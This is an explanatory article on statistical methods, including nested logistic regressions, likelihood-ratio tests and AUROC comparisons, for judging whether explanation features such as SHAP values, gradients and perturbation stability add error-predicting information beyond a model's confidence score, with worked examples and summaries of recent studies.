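# Statistical methods for measuring what explanations add to confidence scores when predicting model errors

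## What it means to add information beyond confidence

People who rely on machine-learning models need some way to tell which predictions to distrust. Most models produce probabilities that offer a rough guide. An image classifier assigns a probability to every class it can choose, and a language model assigns one to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Errors are more common when a model gives its output a low probability, so that probability can serve as a confidence score.

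Researchers have proposed many other warning signs. Some come from explanations of a prediction, such as attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Others come from changing the input slightly and checking whether the prediction changes, from the text of a language model's reasoning, or from the model's internal activations. These signals require extra runs of the model, access to its internals, or a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A new signal is therefore worth using only if adding it to the confidence score predicts errors better than the score alone. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they decide whether a new blood marker improves a prediction of heart disease that already uses age, sex and cholesterol.

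### Notation and two examples

For each prediction, let E be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let C be the confidence score or scores, and let X be the explanation features, meaning any numbers computed from an explanation or from how the model processes an input. An error detector is a second model that learns to predict E from C, X or both. It does not change the original prediction and outputs only a score for how suspicious that prediction is.

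Kalita and Singh (2026) provide an example with images in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They altered each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, a faint blur and JPEG compression. X is the label stability, which is the share of altered copies on which the classifier kept its original label. C is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns a classifier's raw scores (its logits) into probabilities that sum to one, and the largest belongs to the class the model picks. Computing X takes six additional runs of the classifier per image, while C needs no extra runs.

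In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Here X is the hidden state, a long vector of internal activations, at the point where the model gives its answer letter. A hidden-state probe (a small classifier) turns this vector into an error score. In place of C, they used everything they could collect without reading the model's internal activations: token scores, agreement among resampled answers, the letter chosen, the option's text and length, and the wording of the question. Only the token scores and the agreement are confidence scores in the ordinary sense, so this baseline is harder to beat than confidence alone.

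### Two ways to score an error detector

The practice of comparing error detectors with confidence goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested how well maximum softmax probability separated correct predictions from errors on tasks ranging from image classification to speech recognition, and offered it as a simple baseline for later work to beat. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call this probability the canonical baseline for image classifiers.

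Their main measure was the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one error and one correct prediction at random. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores the error as the more suspicious of the two, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{error}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{error}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Lower confidence should mean a higher chance of error, so we flip the sign of confidence before using it as an error score. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROCs for confidence of 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

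The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the same experiments, the classifiers gave their wrong predictions an average probability of 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, which is far too high if read as the chance that the prediction is correct. The ranking was still good because correct predictions tended to get even higher probabilities.

For language models, AUROC also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates pairs of answers to the same question from pairs of answers to different questions. For one certainty score, the logit gap, the chance of ranking a pair correctly was 0.801 across different questions but only 0.583 within the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. A high pooled AUROC can therefore reflect little more than the score's ability to separate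 easy questions from hard ones.

Log loss judges the detector's stated probabilities. If the detector gives prediction *i* an error probability q<sub>i</sub>, the average log loss over *n* predictions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[E_i \ln q_i + (1-E_i)\ln(1-q_i)\right]$$

If a detector estimates a 10% probability of error (q = 0.1), its log loss is 2.30 when the prediction turns out wrong and 0.11 when it turns out right. Lower is better, and the expected loss is lowest when q equals the true probability of error. Dividing every q by ten would make a well-calibrated detector's log loss worse but leave its AUROC unchanged.

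### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A study that presents X as a way to find errors may be answering any of these:

- Does X predict E?
- Does X predict E better than C does?
- Does X improve the prediction of E once C is known?

An explanation measure adds information beyond confidence if combining it with confidence scores predicts errors better than those scores do alone. A measure can predict errors on its own without adding anything to confidence. In Kalita and Singh's main comparison, which averages 48 runs over four datasets, label stability alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.876 for the maximum softmax probability, a confidence score. Adding label stability to a detector that already used the softmax probability and the logit margin (the gap between the top two raw scores) raised the AUROC by 0.001, which is negligible in practice.

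Li and colleagues report the numbers needed for a similar comparison. On the multiple-choice questions with Llama, the baseline reached 0.747, the hidden states alone 0.792, and the two together 0.806. Here the answer to every question on the list is yes. They also set an open-ended task in which the model had to recall the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. With Qwen, the hidden states alone reached 0.944 on this task, which would look excellent if reported without the baseline's 0.989. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised it only to 0.991. The gain of 0.0016 (95% confidence interval 0.0006 to 0.0028) is probably real but tiny.

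Standalone performance can be a misleading guide to which features are worth adding. Shin and Kim compared detectors that measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images. Measuring the distance to images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, improved the standalone AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined each detector with the maximum softmax probability, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points. They attribute this to overlap, because the softmax probability already reflects how well the features separate the classes.

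If X predicts E better than the best possible use of C, then X must contain information that C lacks. The converse is false, because a feature can be a much weaker predictor than confidence and still add to it. A feature can even add information when it has no predictive value alone. Suppose a warning flag is associated with more errors among confident predictions and fewer among unconfident ones. These effects might cancel overall, giving the flag an AUROC of 0.5, but a detector that used both the flag and the confidence score could still benefit from the flag.

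### The null hypothesis

To claim that X adds information is to reject the following hypothesis:

$$P(E = 1 \mid C, X) = P(E = 1 \mid C)$$

X adds no information beyond confidence if, among predictions with the same confidence C, knowing X does not change the probability of an error E. Statisticians call this conditional independence of E and X given C. X and E can still be strongly related overall, as long as the relation disappears when confidence is held fixed.

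Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) make the same point about medical prediction in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*. They argue that the proper comparison is between a model with the established predictors and a model with those predictors plus the new marker, not between the established predictors and the new marker alone. They also note that different tests express this idea as different hypotheses. A logistic regression tests whether the new marker's coefficient is zero, while a comparison of AUROCs tests whether two areas are equal. Both are meant to test the same underlying claim, that the marker adds nothing useful to the established predictors.

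In their proof about error detection, Kalita and Singh take C to be the full set of logits on the unaltered image. They show that if stability (X), meaning how the logits change when the image is altered, is unrelated to correctness once C is fixed, then no detector that uses both can have a higher AUROC than the best detector that uses C alone. Ranking predictions by their true probability of error gives the best ROC curve available from a given set of inputs. Under the null hypothesis, that probability is the same with or without X, so the best curve is also the same.

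This statement applies to ideal detectors, and real ones can do worse. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, combining a feature-distance signal with confidence and entropy (a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are) made error detection worse. Extra information cannot hurt a detector that can ignore it, but a combination rule that gives a weak signal too much weight can do worse than confidence alone. A failed combination therefore shows that this way of using X did not help, but it is poor evidence that X contains no extra information.

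### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and its confidence score has only two levels, high and low. It has high confidence in 600 predictions and gets 60 of them (10%) wrong. It has low confidence in the other 400 and gets 160 (40%) wrong. A yes-or-no flag X, computed from an explanation, marks 120 of the high-confidence predictions and 320 of the low-confidence ones. The table shows two ways the 220 errors could be distributed.

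| Group | Predictions | Errors in case A | Errors in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, flagged | 120 | 12 (10%) | 30 (25%) |
| High confidence, not flagged | 480 | 48 (10%) | 30 (6.25%) |
| Low confidence, flagged | 320 | 128 (40%) | 144 (45%) |
| Low confidence, not flagged | 80 | 32 (40%) | 16 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 220 (22%) |

In case A, the flag adds no information beyond confidence. The error rate is 10% with or without the flag in the high-confidence group, and 40% with or without it in the low-confidence group, so the null hypothesis holds exactly. When confidence is ignored, the flag does predict errors, since flagged predictions are wrong 31.8% of the time (140 of 440) and unflagged ones 14.3% of the time (80 of 560). This difference arises only because the flag appears more often where confidence is low. Case A is therefore pure re-encoding, where X repeats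 information already in C.

In case B the flag appears on the same number of predictions at each confidence level, but the errors are distributed differently. Flagged predictions are wrong four times as often as unflagged ones at high confidence, and a little more than twice as often at low confidence. The null hypothesis is therefore false, and a person who already knows the confidence level still learns something from the flag.

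The AUROC of C is simple to work out by hand. There are 220 errors and 780 correct predictions, which makes 171,600 pairs. In 86,400 of them the error has low confidence and the correct prediction has high confidence, so C ranks the pair correctly. Another 70,800 pairs are ties and count half. That gives 121,800 out of 171,600, or 0.710. The same calculation for the flag, along with the log loss of a detector that assigns each group its observed error rate, gives these results:

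| What the detector uses | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (22% for every prediction) | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| C alone | 0.710 | 0.464 |
| X alone, case A | 0.626 | 0.505 |
| X alone, case B | 0.725 | 0.454 |

In case A, the flag adds no information to confidence, even though its AUROC of 0.626 is well above chance. In case B, the flag has a higher AUROC than confidence (0.725 versus 0.710), which is enough to show that it adds some information. The incremental AUROC measures how much it adds, and equals the AUROC of a detector that uses C and X together minus the AUROC of C alone. This is different from the gap between 0.725 and 0.710, which only compares the flag with confidence.

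### Which confidence score?

C appears on both sides of the null hypothesis, so "beyond confidence" has a definite meaning only when the confidence score is specified. In the worked example, the two confidence levels might be a coarse summary of a probability that the model reports to several decimal places. Within the high group, the 120 flagged predictions might all have a probability of 0.85 and the unflagged ones 0.99. The flag in case B would then add information beyond "high or low" but might add none beyond the probability itself.

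Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their data, where weaker baselines made the hidden states look more valuable. Their first baseline for the multiple-choice task included the text of the model's selected option but not the rest of its response. Llama tends to explain its answers, and adding the full response raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.747 to 0.769. The gain from adding the hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039, although the hidden states had not changed. Qwen usually replies with only a letter, and its gain barely changed. In a separate check, they removed the token scores and the agreement among resampled answers from the baseline. This increased the hidden states' apparent contribution but made the combined detector worse.

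Adding more scores to C does not always make it stronger. *ShiftGuard* found that maximum softmax probability and entropy ranked test images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000, so a baseline with both is barely harder to beat than a baseline with one. Adding question difficulty can matter much more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states improve predictions of correctness beyond what answer length and token probabilities provide. When the baseline also included question difficulty, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little across questions, though they could still separate two answers to the same question.

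The word "confidence" needs care. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), every confidence score is the output of a probe that reads hidden states, which is X in the notation used here. Adding that score to text features raised the AUROC, and the interval for the increase excludes zero. This is evidence that the score adds information beyond the text features, but it doesn't show whether the probe adds anything to token probabilities.

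Whether explanations add information beyond confidence can also depend on the data. Kalita and Singh tested their stability features on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, where the classifiers were badly overconfident. Compared with confidence features, the stability features raised the AUROC by about 0.13 when the detector had trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by 0.009 when it had trained only on clean images.

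## Why explanation features often repeat the confidence score

In case A of the worked example, the warning flag predicted errors only because it appeared more often where confidence was low. Explanation features can do the same for different reasons. Some have the confidence score built into their formula, which is easy to check from the formula alone, without data. Others measure how easily a prediction changes, which depends heavily on how far the winning class is ahead of the others. Even a feature with no such link can track confidence, because a blurred or ambiguous input tends to both lower confidence and alter the explanation.

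### Attributions that add up to the model's output

Many attribution methods are additive. They start from a base value φ<sub>0</sub> and give each of the input's M features a share φ<sub>i</sub> of the difference between that base and the model's output f(x). The base is typically the model's average output or its output on a neutral input such as an empty string, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) explains. The best-known additive method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They require the shares to add up exactly, a property they call local accuracy:

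$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

SHAP meets this requirement because it uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If the input's features are revealed to the model one at a time, the output can change at each step. These changes sum to f(x) minus the base value because each step starts where the last one ended. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders, so the Shapley values have the same sum.

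Suppose a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.50 when both of an input's features are hidden, 0.70 when only the first is revealed, 0.60 when only the second is revealed, and 0.90 when both are. The first feature adds 0.20 if it is revealed first and 0.30 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The second feature adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The base value of 0.50 plus the two Shapley values equals 0.90, which is the confidence score.

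A detector that receives all the attributions can therefore recover the confidence score by adding them up. A logistic regression can do this by giving every attribution the same weight. If such a detector matches the AUROC of confidence, it may only be computing this sum.

The result does not depend on how SHAP treats missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Lundberg and Lee's theory does not specify the value function, the rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing. Different rules divide the total differently and may change the base value, but the base value and the SHAP values still add up to f(x), the output with every feature present.

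The sum of the SHAP values depends on which output SHAP explains. If that output is the probability of the predicted class, the sum gives the maximum softmax probability. If it is the predicted class's logit, the sum gives that logit, which can be a weaker confidence score. In Kalita and Singh's main comparison, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.804, against 0.876 for the softmax probability. For a credit model, SHAP might instead explain the probability of default for every applicant. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 then indicate equal confidence, so a linear detector cannot turn the sum into a confidence score, although a decision tree can.

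Some detectors receive only a summary of the attributions, such as the sum of their absolute values. This sum can't be smaller than the distance between f(x) and the base value. If the base value is 0.50, a prediction with probability 0.99 must have a sum of at least 0.49, while one with probability 0.55 could have a sum as low as 0.05. The sum will therefore tend to rise with confidence, unless uncertain predictions have many large attributions that cancel out. Dividing each attribution by the sum removes the exact link to f(x), but the scaled values may still be correlated with confidence.

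The same link is looser for LIME, another additive method. LIME fits a linear regression to the model's behaviour around one input, whereas SHAP uses Shapley values (*The Need for Standardized Explainability*, 2020). The regression need not match the model's output exactly at that input. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes that additive methods in general aim only to approximate the model near the input. In the example above, a regression that weights the four outputs equally has an intercept of 0.475 and coefficients of 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.875, close to the true 0.90. The intercept changes between inputs, so a detector needs it as well as the coefficients to approximate the confidence score.

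Attributions can also reveal which class the model chose. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that methods which compute a separate explanation for each class, including SHAP and LIME, can leak information about the selected class and make it look more likely than it is. They worry that people will misread the explanations, but the leak also matters for error detection. If a model is wrong more often when it predicts "cat" than when it predicts "truck", a detector could infer the predicted class from the attributions and flag every "cat" prediction. The predicted class is known without the attributions, so it belongs in the baseline along with the confidence score.

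### Gradients that shrink as confidence grows

Gradient-based explanations measure how much a small change to the input, or to something inside the model, would change the loss. The true class is unknown when the model makes a prediction, so a common workaround is to treat the predicted class as the correct one. If p is its probability, the loss is −ln p. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper about protecting training data, writes out the derivative of this loss with respect to each logit s<sub>c</sub>:

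$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c \text{ is the class used as the label} \\ p_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute values. The predicted class contributes 1 − p. The other classes contribute their own probabilities, which also sum to 1 − p, so the norm is

$$\lVert \nabla_s \ell \rVert_1 = (1-p) + (1-p) = 2(1-p)$$

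For example, if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its L1 norm is 0.6. The norm stays the same however the remaining 0.3 is split between the other two classes. As an error score, the norm ranks predictions exactly as low confidence does, so the two have the same AUROC on every dataset. The same is true of a model with a single yes-or-no logit, for which *Mixed Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2023) gives the norm as 1 − p for a positive label.

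The Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) depends slightly on the other classes. It is 0.374 in the example and would be 0.367 if the other two probabilities were 0.15 each. It still adds no information beyond the full list of softmax probabilities.

Saliency maps usually show gradients with respect to pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient at any earlier layer, including the input pixels, is the logit gradient multiplied by the transpose of a matrix J, which describes how the logits respond to changes at that layer. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) uses this formula to explain why gradients throughout an overconfident network can collapse. The logit gradient shrinks towards zero, and the earlier gradients shrink with it. J may hold information that confidence lacks, but raising p from 0.60 to 0.99 reduces the L1 norm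 of the logit gradient from 0.80 to 0.02, a factor of 40. Unless J varies by a similar amount between inputs, the overall size of a saliency map will mostly follow confidence.

Researchers can avoid this factor by taking the gradient of the predicted class's logit instead of its loss. The gradient of the predicted class's probability doesn't help, because its L1 norm with respect to the logits is 2p(1 − p), which also depends only on confidence. Using the true class as the label in the loss is worse, because the norm becomes 2(1 − p<sub>true</sub>), which is at least 1 for every wrong prediction. The feature then contains part of the answer the detector is supposed to predict.

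### An energy score that approximately contains confidence

The link can also be harder to see. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (Cacioli, 2026) studies predictive coding networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The network's energy is the sum of these prediction errors and the cross-entropy loss at the output (the −ln p loss used above). To test a prediction, the probe fixes the output to each of the K possible classes in turn, lets the rest of the network settle, and records the energy. A class with low energy fits the input well, and the gap M between the two lowest energies serves as a confidence score.

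This score seems to use much more than the softmax output, because every layer contributes to the energy. Cacioli argues that for networks trained with cross-entropy, most of the useful signal is the softmax margin anyway. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of the top two classes, then

$$M \approx \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} + (R_2 - R_1)$$

where R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are leftover contributions from the other layers. The first term equals the logit margin. Nothing in training pushes the second term to be larger for correct predictions than for errors, so Cacioli expects it to act mostly as noise.

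Unlike the SHAP identity, this is an approximation that depends on substantial assumptions. One is that settling barely changes the network, which held in the experiments, where the energy fell by only 0.08% over 13 steps. Another is that the network's top-down predictions match its internal representation when the output is fixed to the correct class. Even if all the assumptions hold, a term that training did not align with correctness could still happen to correlate with it, so Cacioli does not claim a formal upper bound on the probe's performance.

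In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the probe had a lower AUROC than the softmax margin in every condition. At the end of training, with no noise added to the settling process, the gap ranged from 0.009 to 0.105. The experiments used small networks, a single random seed and 1,280 test images.

A follow-up, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026), used ten seeds and changed the training loss. It compared standard networks with networks trained on squared error and with bidirectional networks, which also use squared error and send predictions both up and down the layers.

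| Training | Softmax AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, cross-entropy | 0.842 | 0.760 | −0.082 |
| Standard, squared error | 0.836 | 0.799 | −0.037 |
| Bidirectional, squared error | 0.824 | 0.832 | +0.008 |

The probe beat softmax by a small margin in all ten bidirectional networks. Cacioli had planned to attribute any such gain to richer settling dynamics, but a preregistered check failed because activations moved only 1.6 times as much as in the standard networks, and the check required a factor of ten. The gain therefore more likely came from removing cross-entropy.

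It is less clear why the loss matters. Cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times larger than squared error did, and Cacioli suggests that large logits favour the softmax score. Dividing the logits by about 15 lowered the softmax AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789 and removed 66% of the gap. But in the table, switching from cross-entropy to squared error raised the probe's AUROC by 0.039 and lowered that of softmax by only 0.006. Most of the change came from a better probe, which the size of the logits does not explain. Cacioli also proposes the rescaled softmax score as a fairer baseline. It is the wrong baseline for deciding whether a probe adds information, because anyone who has the original score, with an AUROC of 0.841, would have no reason to replace it with the rescaled one, at 0.789.

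Both studies compare the probe with softmax instead of combining them, so they don't rule out a small incremental gain. They also score each method on its own errors. In the follow-up's cross-entropy networks, the class with the lowest energy was correct 69.2% of the time, while the softmax prediction was correct 78.5% of the time. The two AUROCs are therefore computed on different values of E, which may explain part of the gap.

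### Why small perturbations mostly flip close calls

Stability features do not contain confidence by definition. They are related to it through the geometry of the logits. Let γ be the logit margin. When someone alters the image, the logits move by some vector Δ, the displacement. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can flip the prediction only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

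where ‖Δ‖<sub>2</sub> is the Euclidean length of the displacement. To overtake the winner, a rival class has to close a gap of at least γ. The fall in the winner's logit and the rise in the rival's must therefore add up to at least γ. Two numbers a and b can never sum to more than √2 times √(a² + b²), and this square root is at most the length of the whole displacement.

Suppose the logits are 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.8. A slight blur lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, which flips the prediction. The displacement has length 0.71, and √2 times this is 1.0, which exceeds the margin. If the margin had been 3, no displacement of that length could have flipped the prediction. The inequality holds for any classifier and any alteration, but a small margin only makes a flip possible. It doesn't guarantee one, because the logits may move in a way that leaves the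 same class with the highest logit.

For some predictions, confidence alone is enough to establish stability in advance. Kalita and Singh measured displacements on a set of unlabelled images and used them to choose a margin above which a flip should be rare. Allowing a 5% failure rate, they certified 23% of new images as stable without altering them. Only 0.02% of images were both certified and flipped.

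For the rest, stability depends on both the margin and the displacement. The margin is already part of C, so stability can add information only if displacement helps separate errors from correct predictions with the same logits. In their proof, they assume the redundancy condition, which is that displacement does not help in this way.

They tested this by sorting the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin (stratification, covered in a later section). Within groups, the size of the displacement predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.515. The AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs, about what chance would produce. Label stability reached 0.535. Errors and correct predictions with similar margins moved by similar amounts, so whether they flipped depended largely on the margin.

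### How much stability added in practice

The main stability measure in the study is a consistency score. It is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation, where the deviation is the mean absolute change in the top probability across the altered copies. Kalita and Singh compared it with the maximum softmax probability in 201 evaluations of unaltered test data, covering five groups of models:

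| Models | Runs | Softmax AUROC | Consistency AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer trained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer trained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five output layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

The consistency score was worse on average in every group. It was 0.057 worse in the first group (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and computing it took roughly 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction. Changing how the score weighted its two parts made almost no difference.

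In the nested comparison, the 0.001 gain from label stability mentioned earlier became a 0.001 loss when the detector also received confidence deviation. A slight loss is possible because each model was tested on data it had not been fitted to, where useless inputs can slightly worsen predictions.

Stability also failed on high-confidence predictions, where an extra warning would have been most valuable. Among predictions with a softmax probability of at least 0.90, there were about 15 errors for every 600 images. Label stability detected these errors no better than chance (0.508), while the margin scored 0.773.

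In the same study, label stability had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the margin. This fell to 0.07 once the analysis controlled for the softmax probability, using partial correlation, which a later section covers. Kalita and Singh take the drop as a sign that stability mostly re-expresses confidence. It does show that the softmax probability accounts for almost all of the link between stability and the margin. But the margin is itself a confidence score, so the result doesn't directly measure whether stability helps predict errors. The evidence that stability adds little comes from the nested comparison and the test within margin groups.

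One score computed from altered copies of the images did predict errors better than confidence on unaltered test data. Averaging the model's probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939 on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for the ordinary softmax probability. The paper's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that averaging gives a better estimate of the same underlying probability, whereas counting disagreements only adds a noisier view of it. A better function of the original logits than the maximum softmax probability might do just as well without any copies.

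### When the original confidence is misleading

The redundancy condition can fail if something has corrupted the original logits. Two images may then have the same confidence, one because the model recognises the object and the other because noise resembles evidence for the wrong class. An alteration that removes some of the noise will change the model's output more for the second image.

Kalita and Singh found this pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption. With all 19 pooled, the consistency score was slightly worse than softmax confidence (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four kinds of random noise it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful alteration on these noisy images, where a score that used blur alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse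 than the margin.

Adding stability features to confidence features helped more where the model was more overconfident, as measured by how far its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. On noise, this gap was 38 percentage points. Across the 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between overconfidence and the benefit of adding stability features was 0.88. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than 19 independent tests would give because several of the corruptions are similar.

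Adding the stability features raised the AUROC on noise by about 0.13, but the gain fell to 0.009 when the detector had trained only on clean images, and to 0.002 when it had trained on every family of corruption except noise. Training on other kinds of noise preserved about half of the gain (+0.067). When blur was the family left out of training, adding the features lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The altered copies contain the information, but the way to use it differs between corruptions.

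Adversarial images are images that an attacker has changed to cause confident mistakes. At the smallest attack size, the consistency score separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. Attackers who also optimised for stability could push detection below chance, but doing so made most of their attacks fail.

### Inputs that change both signals

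X and C can also be related because they depend on the same properties of the input. A smudged digit may produce both a low probability and a scattered attribution map, even if neither is computed from the other. X can add more information in this case than when an algebraic identity links it to C, because confidence may be a noisy measure of difficulty, and a second measure can then help.

The size of an explanation is an early example. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented VeriX+, which looks for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve a prediction. A verification program proves that if those pixels stay fixed, no change to the others within a given limit can alter the predicted class. The set is minimal, meaning every pixel in it is needed, though a smaller set might exist elsewhere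 in the image. The explanation feature X is the size of this set.

For geometric reasons, explanations should tend to get smaller as confidence rises. When the winning class has a larger lead, more pixels can change at once without changing the prediction, so fewer have to stay fixed. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the average explanation contained 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for errors.

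The input itself can affect explanation size. Wu and colleagues tested the same network on images altered by an attack on a different network, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 24%. Explanations for the predictions it still got right grew to 466 pixels on average, larger than those for errors on ordinary images. A size limit chosen on ordinary digits would therefore flag many correct predictions on attacked ones. The gap in average explanation size between errors and correct predictions also narrowed, from 222 pixels to 96. In a test set that mixed both kinds of image, some of the apparent ability of explanation size to predict errors would come from distinguishing attacked images from ordinary ones.

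Some causes of error leave both signals unchanged, so X misses the same errors as C. Kalita and Singh found many stable errors, meaning wrong predictions that persist when the image is slightly altered, on a set of retinal scans. Drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network recognised these animals only 9% of the time, yet an average of 82% of the altered copies kept their original predicted label. Small alterations to the image cannot reveal a mistake caused by the class frequencies the model learned in training.

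Wu and colleagues then combined explanation size with confidence. They took 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions from each of two datasets and trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on both signals. It identified errors with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give about 50%. They also plotted ROC curves for each signal separately and judged explanation size competitive with confidence. But they did not report a matching classifier trained on confidence alone, so their results don't show how much of the 82% came from the explanations.

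## Comparing a confidence-only model with one that adds explanation features

A nested comparison includes the confidence-only detector that Wu and colleagues' study lacked. It works in four steps:

1. Collect predictions with known outcomes, and record E, C and X for each.
2. Fit a detector that predicts E from C.
3. On the same predictions, fit a second detector of the same kind that uses both C and X.
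4. Compare how well the two detectors fit the outcomes.

When X consists of only a few numbers, the usual tool for the last step is the likelihood-ratio test.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Let q be the probability that a prediction is wrong. A logistic regression assumes that the log odds of an error, ln(q / (1 − q)), are a weighted sum of the inputs. The two detectors are then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 C$$

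$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 X$$

If X adds nothing, β<sub>2</sub> is zero. The log-likelihood ℓ of a detector is the sum, over all predictions, of the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This is the average log loss L multiplied by −n. Fitting a regression means choosing the coefficients that make ℓ as large as possible. The larger regression can always set β<sub>2</sub> to zero, so it never fits the same data worse than the smaller one. The test measures how much better it fits:

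$$\Lambda = 2(\ell_{CX} - \ell_{C}) = 2n(L_{C} - L_{CX})$$

Even a useless feature improves the fit a little by chance. Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution if the null hypothesis is true, the confidence-only regression has the right form, and the sample is large. The distribution's degrees of freedom and mean both equal the number of extra coefficients. With two extra coefficients, Λ averages about 2 under these conditions and exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

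In case B of the worked example, a third regression can include the product of C and X, which lets the flag have a different effect at each confidence level. This regression is saturated, meaning it has as many coefficients as groups (four), so it reproduces every group's error rate exactly.

| Inputs | Coefficients | Log-likelihood | Λ against C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | −464.25 | |
| C and X | 3 | −440.45 | 47.6 on 1 degree of freedom |
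| C, X and their product | 4 | −439.94 | 48.6 on 2 degrees of freedom |

If the flag added nothing, a value of 48.6 or more would occur about three times in 100 billion. In the three-coefficient regression, the flag multiplies the odds of an error by 4.1. Adding the product raises Λ by only 1.0, no more than expected by chance, so these data give no good evidence that the flag's effect on the odds depends on confidence. In case A, the error rates are the same with and without the flag, and Λ is exactly zero.

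Λ grows with the sample size. With 100,000 predictions and the same error rates, it would be about 4,860, although the flag would be no more useful. The drop in average log loss, from 0.464 to 0.440, does not grow with the sample size. Neither does the gain in AUROC, which has separate tests, covered in a section below.

### Why the baseline needs a flexible form

The first regression assumes that the log odds of an error change by the same amount for every step in confidence. If this is wrong, a feature can look informative by correcting the shape of the curve. Here is an example with 600 predictions at three confidence levels:

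| Confidence | Predictions | Observed error rate | Rate fitted by the linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 40% | 45.5% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 35% | 23.9% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 5% | 10.5% |

The error rate barely falls between 0.5 and 0.7 and then drops sharply. The linear regression cannot fit this curve, so it underestimates the errors in the middle group. Now let X be C squared. X adds no information because it depends only on C, yet adding it to the regression gives Λ = 22.9 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about two in a million.

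The norm of the probability gradient, 2p(1 − p), is also a quadratic function of confidence. It would pass the test against a linear baseline whenever the true relationship between confidence and error is curved.

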